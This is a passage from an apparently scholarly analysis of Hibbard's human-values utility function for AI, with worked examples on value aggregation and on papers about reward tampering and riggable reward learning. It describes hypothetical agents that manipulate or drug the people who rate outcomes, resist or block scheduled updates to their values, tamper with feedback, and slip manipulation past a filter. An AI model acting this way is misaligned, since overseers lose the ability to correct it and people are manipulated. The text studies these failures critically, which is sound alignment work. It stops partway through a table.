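Even if every prediction is correct, the design may harm the model humans. If they can suffer, the agent causes suffering whenever it predicts a painful future so that it can avoid that future.

Hibbard's reasons for expecting advanced AI support this objection. He argues that neuroscience shows brains explain minds, so technology will create artificial brains with minds like our own. If he is right, a model that reproduced the workings of Ann's brain in enough detail would presumably have a mind too. His design also gives the agent a reason to use detailed models, because more detail can make the valuations more accurate.

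However, a program can sometimes predict a person's answers without reproducing her mind, just as a husband can predict what his wife will say. Since the score favors short programs, one that captures Ann's habits could score better than a much longer one that simulates her neurons. But her habits may not be enough to predict her reaction to a future unlike anything she has known.

The designers might not be able to tell whether the model was conscious. The method appeals to Hibbard because nobody has to understand how the model works inside, but that is where any evidence of a mind would be. Asking the model of Ann whether she is conscious would not help, because the real Ann would say yes, and an accurate model of her would give the same answer whether or not it was conscious.

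In equation 7.7, the model human has already gone through the predicted experience when the agent asks about it, so most of any suffering would come from the prediction rather than the question. Any agent that predicted people in this much detail would raise the same problem, whatever its utility function. Even a small probability of suffering matters because there are so many runs. If each of 10^10 runs has a one-in-a-million chance of containing real suffering, the expected number of runs with suffering is 10,000.

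The utility function does not correct for this. It counts the valuations of the real people on the designers' list and uses the model humans only to estimate those valuations. Even if all the real people would object to the practice, their objection would not give the agent a reason to prefer one action over another. In the basic equations, the agent makes its predictions before it chooses an action, so the harm has already happened whichever action it takes.

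Hibbard writes that his simulated test environment contains no humans, only a simulation model of them. This assumes that the model humans are not people in the morally relevant sense. Elsewhere he allows that new kinds of beings may deserve to have their values represented, and suggests that the people whose values are already represented decide by consensus whom to add. He does not apply this idea to the model humans.

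He considers whether people should consent to being modeled, and suggests they could agree in return for having their values represented in the agent's choices. Someone who declined to talk with a surrogate could still have her values included, though perhaps less accurately. Someone who opted out completely would have no direct influence on the agent and would depend on other people's compassion. These options protect the real person's privacy. A model of Ann might remember Ann's consent, but it is doubtful that this consent could cover what the model goes through in thousands of terrible futures.

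The designers could reduce the risk that a model of a person has experiences by using the least detailed model that predicts people's answers well enough. A model that only predicts conversations with Ann is less likely to have experiences than a simulation of her whole life. But a less detailed model is more likely to mispredict her reaction to an unfamiliar future, the kind of future for which the agent most needs her valuation.

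## What stops the agent from changing the people it asks?

In equation 7.7, a model human rates a predicted experience after going through it, and by then the experience may have changed her. Suppose the acting agent considers drugging the water supply, which would leave people idle and forgetful but delighted with everything. The drugged people would rate their lives 0.95, while people today would rate the same future 0.1. The best plan without the drug would get 0.7 both from people today and from the people who live through it. Equation 7.7 uses the drugged people's ratings, so the agent chooses the drug.

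The model correctly predicts that drugged people would say 0.95. A model-based utility function doesn't prevent the problem, since the agent hasn't forged any observations. The agent is supposed to raise people's ratings by changing the world, but people are part of the world, so it can also raise the ratings by changing the people. Hibbard illustrates the problem with an agent that first earns its reward by helping a man, then operates on his brain so that the reward keeps coming whether it helps him or not.

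### Asking people before the agent can change them

Hibbard's solution lets people judge a future from an earlier time. In the expression u_d(z')(h_d(z')), the state sequence z' appears twice. The first z' means that Ann judges by the values she holds at the end of that future, and the second determines what she judges. Hibbard replaces the first z' with z_x, a state sequence that ends at the earlier time from which Ann judges.

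Present Ann has not lived through the future, so the agent has to show it to her. It runs two copies of the environment model, one at the end of z_x, which contains Ann as she is now, and one at the end of z', which contains the world she would live in. Present Ann explores that world through pictures and sound. When she chooses what to look at or listen to, the agent reads her choice from the first copy, collects the matching sights and sounds from the second, and plays them to her. This continues until she gives a rating.

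Equation 7.9 averages her ratings in the same way as equation 7.7:

u_d(z_x)(h_d(z')) = Σ_z'' P(z'' | z_x) w(z'') / Σ_z'' P(z'' | z_x)

Each z'' is now a continuation of z_x in which Ann explores the future and rates it. The agent knows only the history h_x up to the time of judging, and several state sequences could have produced it. Equation 7.10 averages over them:

u_d(h_x)(h_d(z')) = Σ_z_x P(z_x | h_x, q_m) u_d(z_x)(h_d(z'))

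Equation 7.11 combines the ratings of everyone on the designers' list into a single number, u_q(h', z', h_x), at first by a simple average. Equation 7.12 then averages over the state sequences that the future h' could involve:

u_human_values(h_m, h_x, h') = Σ_z' P(z' | h', q_m) u_q(h', z', h_x)

This is the three-argument utility function.

| Argument | What it determines | In the drug example |
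|---|---|---|
| h_m | the history from which the agent learned its model | everything the agent has observed up to today |
| h_x | the time at which people judge | today, before anyone has taken the drug |
| h' | the future they judge | the years after the drug enters the water |

Equation 7.13 sets the time of judging to the present:

u_human_values(h_m, h') = u_human_values(h_m, h_m, h')

Drugging the water now scores 0.1 and the other plan 0.7, so the agent doesn't drug the water. It can't change the people it asks, because h_m has already happened.

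The drawback is that people judge futures they have seen but not experienced, and only over a short interval at the end of z'. Hibbard concedes that a visualization is less accurate than experience, but he thinks it reasonable to expect that people as a whole would give low ratings to the catastrophes they see. A future could also mislead people even if nobody has altered them.

The repair removes only one motive for changing people. Present judges care about how future people behave as well as how happy they are. If the judges would rate highly a future in which everyone shared their politics, the agent has a reason to convert dissenters.

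### When the judges' values go out of date

If the judges stayed as they were on the day the agent started, their values would govern the world forever. Hibbard asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern our world today. He considers fixed values a bigger risk than a changing utility function, so he has the agent periodically relearn people's values along with its model.

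Suppose people today would rate a future built around roads 0.6 and one built around railways 0.4, but in twenty years they will rate roads 0.3 and railways 0.8. An agent with permanent judges keeps building roads after people have come to dislike them, while an agent with updated judges switches to railways.

But today's agent evaluates the update by today's ratings. If it foresees that the update will make it build railways, it values the update at 0.4 and preventing the update at 0.6. It could prevent the update by altering its own program or by keeping people's tastes from changing. Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. He compares the agent to one that has to maximize utility under constraints and therefore acts to remove them.

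At first sight, Hibbard's Proposition 8.1 seems to rule this out, because it states that an optimal agent will not choose to modify itself. The proposition concerns policies that choose two things after each history, an action a' and the policy π' to use from then on. The value of such a policy is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π', ha'), where ⟨a', π'⟩ = π(h)

v(π, ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) v(π, hao)

The optimal agent, π*, always chooses the action and the next policy that together have the highest value.

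Hibbard proves the proposition by contradiction. Suppose that after some history h, an agent following π* gains by taking action a' and switching to another policy π'. Then π' must be worth more than π* after a', averaged over the observations that could follow, so it must be worth more after at least one observation o. The current utility u(ha'o) is the same for both policies, so the difference must come from the next choice. But π* already makes the most valuable choice available, so π' can't make a better one.

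The proof assumes that the environment cannot alter the agent's program, that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, and that the agent can calculate these values exactly. A real agent would have to approximate the values, and it would run on hardware that other people or machines could alter.

Even with these assumptions, the proposition covers only changes that the agent chooses because they raise its expected utility. It does not cover scheduled updates, which happen whether or not the agent would choose them. The reasoning behind the proof even suggests that the agent will resist these updates. Keeping its current utility function is the best policy as measured by that function, so an update can only lower its expected utility or leave it unchanged.

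### Motivated value selection

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, analyzed the same conflict in agents that learn their values while acting on them. Such an agent's current values give it a reason to influence which new ones it learns. It might choose to ask people who will give convenient answers, or not ask at all.

One example comes from a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. An agent is unsure whether it should value cake or death and gives each a probability of 0.5. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask a person about its values first. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will end up with one cake or three deaths, each with probability 0.5. By its current values, these outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1, so it doesn't ask.

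The agent mistakenly judges its later actions by its current values, as the road-building agent does. Suppose it instead judges each outcome by the values it will hold when that outcome occurs. Asking is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. But if it already knows the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1 while not asking is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question to stay uncertain.

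Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. No action may change the probability that the agent expects, on average, to assign to any set of values. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must therefore already value only cake. It can still learn from a question whose answer it doesn't know.

This rule is not quite enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know whether cake or death is the easier one to make. If it expects a reliable person to tell it that the right value is the harder one to satisfy, listening will lower its expected utility from 1.5 to 1. Cake and death remain equally probable, so listening doesn't break the rule, but the agent still has a reason to avoid listening. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact, such as "cake is easy". He does not know how to build an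 agent that satisfies this requirement, and he allows that it may be too strong to be useful.

He proposes a simpler alternative, in which the agent receives compensation when its values change. If its utility function changes from u to v, its new utility is

v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change)

where E stands for the expected value. If the agent expects 4 from v after the change and 10 from u without it, the compensation is 6. It expects a total of 10 either way, so it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. Armstrong proves that it will act purely on u before the change and purely on v afterwards.

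Because of this indifference, the agent has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values, and it might create helpers that lack the mechanism. It would also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now. If the road-building agent worked this way, it would ruin the only good railway route to make a road slightly better.

In an email to the researcher Benja Fallenstein, Hibbard (2015) described motivated value selection as one case of the inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition, and argued that his self-modeling agent can avoid it. This agent learns from past experience to predict the value of an action, and what it learns can include how its utility function changes. Those changes would then be part of what the agent pursues instead of a separate rule that it has a reason to remove.

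### A filter for changed judges

The self-modeling agent looks back instead of planning ahead. It calculates how well each of its past actions turned out, learns a program that predicts these scores, and takes the action with the highest predicted score. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, defines the score at time t of an action taken at step i as

pv_t(i, l, k) = Σ_j γ^(j−i) u_human_values(h_l, h_k, h_j) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

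where j runs from i to t. The score adds up people's ratings of everything that has happened since the action, with later events counting less. The denominator corrects for the fact that recent actions have had less time to produce results. The index l determines which history the model comes from, and k determines when people judge.

The choice of k brings back the earlier dilemma. If the same people judge every action, the learned program will treat their values as constant. The design moves k forward as time passes, so the agent may again try to prevent that change. If the people who lived just before each action judge it, so that k = i − 1, the program can learn how values change. But Hibbard points out that the agent then has an incentive to change people. The incentive is indirect, because an action comes too late to change the people who judge it. But it can make people easier to please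 when they judge later actions, so an agent that manipulates people over many steps would raise its scores.

Hibbard chooses k = i − 1 and adds a filter. For each later time n up to t, the agent calculates a difference, δ. It starts with the action's score when people at time n judge it, which is pv_t with k = n. From this it subtracts the score when people just before the action judge it, which is pv_t with k = i − 1. In both scores, l is i − 1.

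The two scores cover the same events and use the same model but have different judges, so a positive δ means people at time n rate those events more highly than people did just before the action. Hibbard offers three alternative conditions for deciding whether the rise is acceptable. Suppose δ is −0.05, +0.01 and +0.02 over the three steps after an action.

| Condition | Requirement | Calculation | Result |
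|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no δ is above 0 | +0.01 and +0.02 are above 0 | fails |
| 2 | the sum of the δs is at most 0 | −0.05 + 0.01 + 0.02 = −0.02 | passes |
| 3 | the sum is at most 0 when the first δ counts once, the second twice, and so on | −0.05 + 0.02 + 0.06 = +0.03 | fails |

The designers pick one condition, and an action that fails it scores 0. Condition 1 rejects an action if ratings rise even briefly. Condition 2 lets an early fall in ratings offset a later rise, so it would accept an action that people resented at first and then slowly learned to love. Condition 3 gives more weight to later changes, so it detects this upward trend.

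The filter can penalize legitimate education because it checks only whether ratings have risen, not whether people would approve of how they have changed. Suppose the agent teaches people to read, and they then rate the following years more highly than they would have before. The δs are positive, so the action fails all three conditions and scores 0, the lowest possible score and the same as for a catastrophe that everyone rates 0. Lessons that made people harder to please would pass. Hibbard himself hopes that advanced AI will educate people, and he expects their values to change as a result.

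The formula also doesn't check whether the agent caused the change. Hibbard describes δ as the rise in value attributable to the action, but the formula doesn't compare the result with how people would have changed without the action. The roads and railways example shows the effect, leaving out a constant factor in the scores. If the agent accepts the update and builds railways, the earlier people rate the result 0.4 and the later people rate it 0.8, so δ is +0.4. Accepting the update therefore scores 0, even if the agent played no part in the change in taste. If the agent blocks the update and builds roads, the earlier people rate the result 0.6 and the later people rate it 0.3, so δ is −0.3 and blocking passes the filter with a score of 0.6.

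The example suggests that Hibbard's answer to Armstrong is incomplete. The agent can learn that the judges change from one action to the next. But when it scores an action, it still uses the people who lived before the action to judge everything after it, so an action that preserves their influence can score well. Hibbard excludes actions that would directly modify the agent's program, but acknowledges that indirect ways of modifying it, such as building another agent to do so, are too subtle for a simple filter to catch.

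Some manipulation would also pass. If people's ratings are falling by 0.03 for other reasons, the agent can push them up by 0.02 and still have a δ of −0.01. A slow campaign of persuasion passes until its effects appear. Because people rate only what actually happened, the agent could also teach them to dread every alternative to its plans without changing δ.

Finally, the filter can only mark actions that the agent has already taken. Marking them prevents similar actions in future only to the extent that the learned program generalizes. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine proving that it will, and suggests estimating the probability instead. The agent may also have to manipulate people at least once before it can learn that manipulation scores 0.

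### Values the agent can discover but not choose

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out in general when an agent can steer the learning of its own goal, and compares three instructions. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what that reward is. An agent told to maximize the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. The third instruction is to maximize the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it can't learn from that note what would otherwise have been there.

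Equation 7.7 judges outcomes by human values that the agent can still influence, while equation 7.13 uses values fixed earlier, which the agent can no longer change. Periodically updating those values gives the agent another chance to influence them.

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, so the agent's experience merely provides evidence about it. If R is a reward function, μ a possible environment and h a complete history, this means

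P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

A process is *unriggable* if the agent expects to learn the same reward function, on average, whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 and being a doctor a reward of 1. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The child can still influence it, because if the parents would disagree, the choice of parent decides the career. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable,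 because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

A riggable process can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because that gives 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father gives 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that with an unriggable process, an agent following the best policy never accepts a loss that is guaranteed under all the reward functions it might learn. They also prove that every riggable process would lead to such a loss after some relabeling of its reward functions.

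An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. For example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse this goal, so that it wants its own side to lose. Its chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the goal, because losing is much easier than winning.

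Armstrong and colleagues also show that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The best behavior is the same for both, so the chess player would reverse its goal under the counterpart too. The reward functions in the counterpart can be strange mixtures that nobody intended, so an uninfluenceable process does not guarantee a sensible goal.

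In a small simulated grid version of the career example, an agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. It lost 0.1 reward each turn, and until it asked, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right. The experiment compared this standard agent with a counterfactual one, for which the correct career was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had walked straight to her. The table counts the mother's answer as correct for both agents.

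| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned to do | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother "banker", father "doctor" | visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both "doctor" | ask nobody and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| any combination, all equally likely | ask the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| the same answer, either equally likely | ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

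In the first case, the standard agent already knows the mother will say "banker", but that answer does not become its goal until it hears her say it. In the second case, it avoids both parents because hearing "doctor" would reduce the reward it expects.

One could also apply the counterfactual method to Hibbard's judges. The history h_x would then be an imagined one in which the agent never acts, so people's values could develop without its influence. They might come to prefer railways, and the agent could neither cause nor prevent this. But after fifty years of living with a powerful agent, real people might have little in common with the imagined people who judged on their behalf, whose judgments would not reflect anything real people had learned from the agent's schools.

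Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process avoids this, but its designers must get a lot right in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

### Tampering with human feedback

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *feedback tampering* for an agent's influence on the way people train or update its reward function. The paper uses causal diagrams to analyze when an agent has an incentive to do this. If no causal path runs from the agent's action through people's feedback to the quantity it maximizes, the agent has no incentive to tamper with the feedback. If there is such a path, the agent may have an incentive, but the diagram can't prove that it does.

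In one example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds in a grid. Its user wants only diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two squares that change the rewards directly. A standard reward-maximizing agent makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collects everything.

Everitt and colleagues then consider agents that judge all future states by their current reward function, so they gain nothing from getting a more generous one later. Such an agent avoids the user if it foresees that the correction would make it stop collecting rocks. But if it plans as though its current reward function will control all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

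Hibbard's basic equations, read literally, describe an agent that does not foresee its updates. The term max_a v(ha) models every later action as chosen by the agent's current utility function. The agent would therefore have no reason to block a scheduled update, although it might start building roads that it later abandoned. Agents have an incentive to block updates when they predict their own later choices, as the self-modeling agent is designed to do.

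Other agents in the study treat people's feedback as evidence of what those people intended. Such an agent has reason to make the feedback more informative, but not to bias it. This could still be harmful, since the agent might forcefully interrogate the user, as Everitt and colleagues note. The agent also relies on its designers' assumptions about how feedback relates to intentions. If those assumptions are wrong, it may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

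These results rely on the diagram's causal assumptions, among them that the reward function is private to the agent, meaning that changing it does not directly affect anything else in the world. This is plausible for a number stored in a computer, but it fails when the utility function comes from people's values, because people act on their values. An agent that ignores future updates could still convert dissenters because its present judges would like the result, and the converts would then be among its judges at the next update.

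## How are the answers of many people made into one number?

Equation 7.9 gives one person's valuation of a future, but the agent needs a single utility for each future so that it can compare futures. Without a way to combine people's valuations, the utility function could represent only one person. Hibbard points out that a powerful agent would make that person a dictator.

He considers three ways to combine them. Equation 7.11 takes the mean over everyone on the designers' list, D, where |D| is the number of people on it:

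u_q(h', z', h_x) = Σ_d u_d(h_x)(h_d(z')) / |D|

With the mean, moderate gains for many people can outweigh a severe loss for a few. The philosopher John Rawls objected to judging a society by its average well-being. He argued that people should choose its rules without knowing what position they would hold in it, and that economic and social inequalities should bring the greatest benefit to the least well-off. Hibbard turns this idea into equation 7.14, which uses only the lowest valuation:

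u_q(h', z', h_x) = min_d u_d(h_x)(h_d(z'))

Equation 7.14 keeps only part of Rawls's theory. His first principle gives everyone an equal right to basic liberties, but the equation protects liberty only to the extent that people's ratings depend on it.

Hibbard rejects taking the minimum of people's values as politically unrealistic, because even the most progressive societies help people other than the worst off. The minimum also fails if one inconsolable person rates every future 0, because every minimum is then 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one future over another.

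He adopts a compromise, equation 7.15, which applies a function f to each valuation before taking the mean:

u_q(h', z', h_x) = Σ_d f(u_d(h_x)(h_d(z'))) / |D|

The function f takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns another. Its output rises with its input, but more and more slowly, so raising a low valuation adds more than raising a high one by the same amount. Hibbard compares its role to progressive taxation and means-tested welfare.

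He does not specify f beyond these conditions, and many functions meet them. Suppose three people rate future A at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and future B at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5.

| Rule | Future A | Future B | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean | 0.633 | 0.567 | A |
| minimum | 0.1 | 0.5 | B |
| mean of f(x) = log10(1 + 9x) | 0.732 | 0.784 | B |
| mean of f(x) = log2(1 + x) | 0.663 | 0.647 | A |

Both logarithmic functions satisfy Hibbard's conditions, but they lead to opposite choices. Raising someone from 0.1 to 0.2 counts 3.7 times as much as raising someone from 0.8 to 0.9 under the first function, and 1.6 times as much under the second. The designer who picks f therefore decides how much one person's loss counts against other people's gains.

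Hibbard says that the protection of minorities depends on f. Suppose a majority rates future A at 0.9 and a minority rates it at 0.1, while everyone rates future B at 0.6. With the mean, the agent prefers B only if the minority is larger than 37.5% of the population. This threshold falls to 31.4% with log2(1 + x) and to 22.5% with log10(1 + 9x), so the agent still prefers A in all three cases if the minority is 5%.

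### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, argued for adding up utilities without any such function. His theorem assumes that each person and society as a whole choose between gambles by expected utility, and that society respects unanimous preferences between gambles. Under these assumptions, social utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

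Equation 7.11 has this form with equal weights, but the theorem does not require equal weights. According to Harsanyi, whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgments depends on how much is known about the individuals.

Equation 7.15 can violate the condition about unanimity, because the designer's f can make the agent more cautious than everyone on the list. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of leading to a future that everyone rates 1 or one that everyone rates 0. The alternative is a certain future that everyone rates 0.45. If people's ratings are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, everyone prefers the gamble, since its expected utility is 0.5. An agent using log10(1 + 9x) values the gamble at 0.5 and the certain future at 0.703, so it chooses the certain future. An agent using log2(1 + x) makes the same choice, because it values the certain future at 0.536 and the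 gamble at 0.5.

The agent could avoid this by averaging each person's ratings over the possible outcomes before applying f. But suppose only one of two people can have a future she rates 1, and the other gets a future she rates 0. A coin toss gives each an expected rating of 0.5, which log10(1 + 9x) turns into 0.74. Choosing either person outright scores 0.5, so the agent tosses the coin. Once the coin has landed, the same calculation favors tossing again.

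The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses the theorem to argue against adding a term for equality to an AI's utility function. (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI's goal.) It warns that intuitions about distributing good things may not apply to distributing utility. For example, money usually helps a poor person more than a rich one, but their ratings can already reflect this, so applying f as well could count it twice.

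This objection is strongest if the ratings measure people's attitudes to gambles. Hibbard's models of humans rate futures rather than gambles, so a rating of 0.45 need not mean that someone would accept the even chance. If the ratings measure something else, such as contentment, the theorem does not determine how the designer should combine them.

### One person, one vote

Adding valuations makes sense only if one person's 0.6 is comparable with another's. Hibbard admits that there is no rigorous basis for adding them. He relies on the rule that each person can add only between 0 and 1 to the sum, which he compares to the democratic principle of "one person, one vote".

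Different people's utilities are hard to combine because preferences alone do not fix a unit of utility. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Alice, choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, choosing between beer and vodka. Their utility functions give no meaning to the claim that the choice matters twice as much to Alice as to Bob, because doubling all of Alice's utilities would describe the same preferences.

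Hibbard's limit caps each person's influence but does not make it equal. Suppose Ann rates two futures 0.9 and 0.1, while Ben rates them 0.45 and 0.55. If the agent averages the ratings, it takes more than eight people like Ben to outweigh Ann. Hibbard notes that someone who rates every future the same has no influence.

One remedy is to rescale each person's ratings so that their worst future gets 0 and their best gets 1. The forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* calls this max-min normalization. If these two futures were the only ones, Ann's and Ben's preferences would then cancel out. But if Ann would lose her home and Ben would only have a slightly longer commute, rescaling discards the original ratings' information about how much more Ann stands to lose.

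*Statistical normalization methods* argues that the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say is instead to give everyone's utilities the same variance. Suppose there are ten futures. Ann rates one of them 1 and the rest 0, while Ben rates five 1 and five 0. Both already use the full range, but the standard deviation is 0.3 for Ann's ratings and 0.5 for Ben's. Equalizing the variance makes the gap between Ann's two ratings count 1.67 times as much as the gap between Ben's, so she has more influence over the one future she singles out.

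Both remedies make a person's influence depend on which futures the agent includes in the calculation. Adding ten near-copies of Ann's favorite future would change the variance of her ratings, which would change her weight in every other decision. Hibbard's unadjusted ratings avoid this problem, but they give more influence to people who use more of the scale.

He also expects the mean to filter out inconsistencies in individual ratings. If a million people make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the error in their mean is 0.0002. But if everyone rates a future 0.1 too high, the mean is also 0.1 too high.

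### Ratings instead of rankings

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into a group decision. Its best-known result, which Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951, is that a dictatorship is the only method of ranking three or more options that meets all of the following conditions. The method must work for any set of individual rankings and always produce a consistent group ranking. It must also respect unanimous preferences, and the group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two.

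The theorem does not apply to Equation 7.11 because the equation uses ratings, which contain more information than rankings. When only rankings are available, the winner can depend on the voting method. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank three options, and three well-known voting methods each put a different option first.

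Conitzer and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgments of possible responses. Developers usually train a single reward model on everyone's judgments, and the paper argues that developers should openly choose the rule for combining them. In one proposal, which closely resembles Hibbard's design, a model predicts how people with different characteristics would rate a response, and an explicit formula combines the predicted ratings. Unlike Hibbard's design, the proposal uses a representative sample of people, and the ratings are of responses instead of whole futures.

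Even without an explicit formula, the training method combines people's preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual method amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each response by how often people would prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. The match is exact only in an idealized case with unlimited data and a separate score for every response.

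Comparisons alone can fail to show how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. Suppose 60% of people rate A 0.1 higher than B, and 40% rate B 0.8 higher than A. A wins 60% of the comparisons, but B's mean rating is 0.26 higher. If the 60% instead preferred A by 0.8 and the 40% preferred B by 0.1, people's choices would be the same, but A would have the higher mean. Hibbard's agent asks its model humans for ratings, so it can tell these cases apart if the model predicts the ratings correctly.

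Halpern and colleagues also discuss Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities. If one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, the means are equal, but Nash welfare is higher for the first. Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing the mean of the logarithms, so Nash welfare resembles equation 7.15 with f(x) = log x. Hibbard's conditions exclude this function because it falls without limit as x approaches 0. A single rating of 0 would make the product 0, so one inconsolable person would again leave the agent with no preference.

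### What if people exaggerate?

People may also give dishonest ratings to influence the result. Conitzer and colleagues describe someone who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 but expects two other people to give it 6. If she answers honestly, the mean is 5, but if she answers 0, it falls to 4, which is closer to the rating she thinks is right.

Hibbard's agent would question a model of her instead, but an accurate model would reproduce her exaggeration. On a list of a million people, one person can move the mean by at most one millionth, but many people may exaggerate in the same direction.

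The function f can make exaggeration more effective because it is steepest at the bottom of the scale. In the example of A and B, an agent using log2(1 + x) prefers A. If the third person lowers her rating of A from 0.1 to 0, A's score falls from 0.663 to 0.617, and the agent switches to B. With the plain mean, A would stay ahead after the same change, with 0.6 to B's 0.567.

If all three people rate their preferred future 1 and the other 0, A gets ratings of 1, 1 and 0, and B gets 0, 0 and 1. Every increasing f ranks the future with more 1s higher, so the agent chooses A whichever f the designer picked, and the least satisfied person loses the extra protection.

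The median, or middle rating, is harder to manipulate. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, it stays at 6 whether the first person answers 3 or 0. They note that misreporting never helps someone whose only goal is to bring the median closer to her own rating.

But people on Hibbard's list care about which future the agent chooses. Suppose three people rate one future 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, and another 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. The second future has the higher median, 0.6 compared with 0.5. The first person prefers the first future, and by exaggerating her rating of it to 1, she can raise its median to 0.7, above the second's. The median also ignores how badly off a minority is. Future A's median would be 0.9 even if the third person rated it 0.

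### Who is on the list?

The designers compile D when they start the acting agent. Hibbard intends D to represent humanity, but his equations work with any list. If D contained only one person, the agent would serve only her. The owners of a private system could restrict D to themselves and weight each person's ratings by her number of shares. If the third person in the example held half the shares and the others a quarter each, the weighted mean would favor B, by 0.55 to 0.5.

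Hibbard does not take the list of people from the future, because the agent could then create people who are easy to please. But a permanent list would leave out everyone born after the agent started, so he suggests that the current members decide by consensus whom to add. In 2012, he had still left this question open.

He does not define consensus. If it means unanimity, one member can keep out any newcomer. If a majority is enough, the majority could exclude people it dislikes, perhaps including current members. Either way, the people on the first list choose the second, so an unfair choice at the start can last.

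Conitzer and colleagues suggest that small children and non-human animals might need others to represent them. Hibbard lets parents or guardians answer for children but gives animals no representatives, so animals count only if the people on the list care about them.

Suppose the list has 1,000 people, and a fishing plan would make 100 of them lower their ratings by 0.3 because they care about fish. The other 900 would raise theirs by 0.04 because fish would be cheaper. The mean rises by 0.006, so the agent carries out the plan. The number of fish killed affects the agent's choice only if it changes people's ratings.

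People not yet born are in the same position until they join the list. Present members can rate a future beyond their own deaths because the agent shows it to them now. A plan that enriches the present but ruins the world in 200 years therefore gets a low utility only if enough living people rate that future poorly.

### Why do the dead score 0?

If the model predicts that a person on the list will be dead at the time of judging, Hibbard sets her valuation to 0 and keeps her on the list, because removing her could give the agent a reason to kill. In the example, future A has a mean of 0.633. If the dissatisfied third person died and were removed, the mean would rise to 0.9. Counting her as 0 lowers it to 0.6, so the agent gains nothing from her death.

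The agent could also remove people only after they had actually died, just before calculating its next action. Hibbard accepts that this would not motivate the agent to kill, but he objects that the removal would be a scheduled change to the utility function that the agent did not choose. This would create the same kind of inconsistency as scheduled updates of people's values.

The rule depends on when people judge a future, and in equation 7.13 they judge it from the present. If a plan would kill someone next year, the agent uses the rating she gives that plan today, while she is alive. People who have already died score 0 for every future, so they no longer affect the choice. Their wishes for their children or their property count only if living members respect them.

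With the minimum, one member's death would make every future score 0. Replacing the 0 with that member's last rating would not solve this, because a low rating could still hold the minimum down whatever the agent did. Leaving the dead member out, or giving her a higher rating, could reward the agent for killing her. This is one of Hibbard's reasons for preferring equation 7.15.

The rule can hide manipulation from the self-modeling agent's filter, which rejects actions when later people rate the results more highly than earlier people did. Suppose three people would rate some events 0.6 before an action. If the action changes all three so that they later rate the same events 0.8, the difference is +0.2 and the action fails. If it changes two of them and the third dies, the later ratings are 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The mean is then 0.533, so the difference is −0.067 and the action passes, even though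 the survivors were manipulated. The agent still scores the action by the earlier people's ratings, which can be low because of the death.

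## What do the answers say about human values, and what do they leave open?

Every rule for combining ratings takes the ratings as given. Equation 7.9 defines how the agent turns a question, a judge and a future into a rating, but Hibbard leaves most of the details to the designers.

| Choice | Hibbard's definition | Left to the designers |
|---|---|---|
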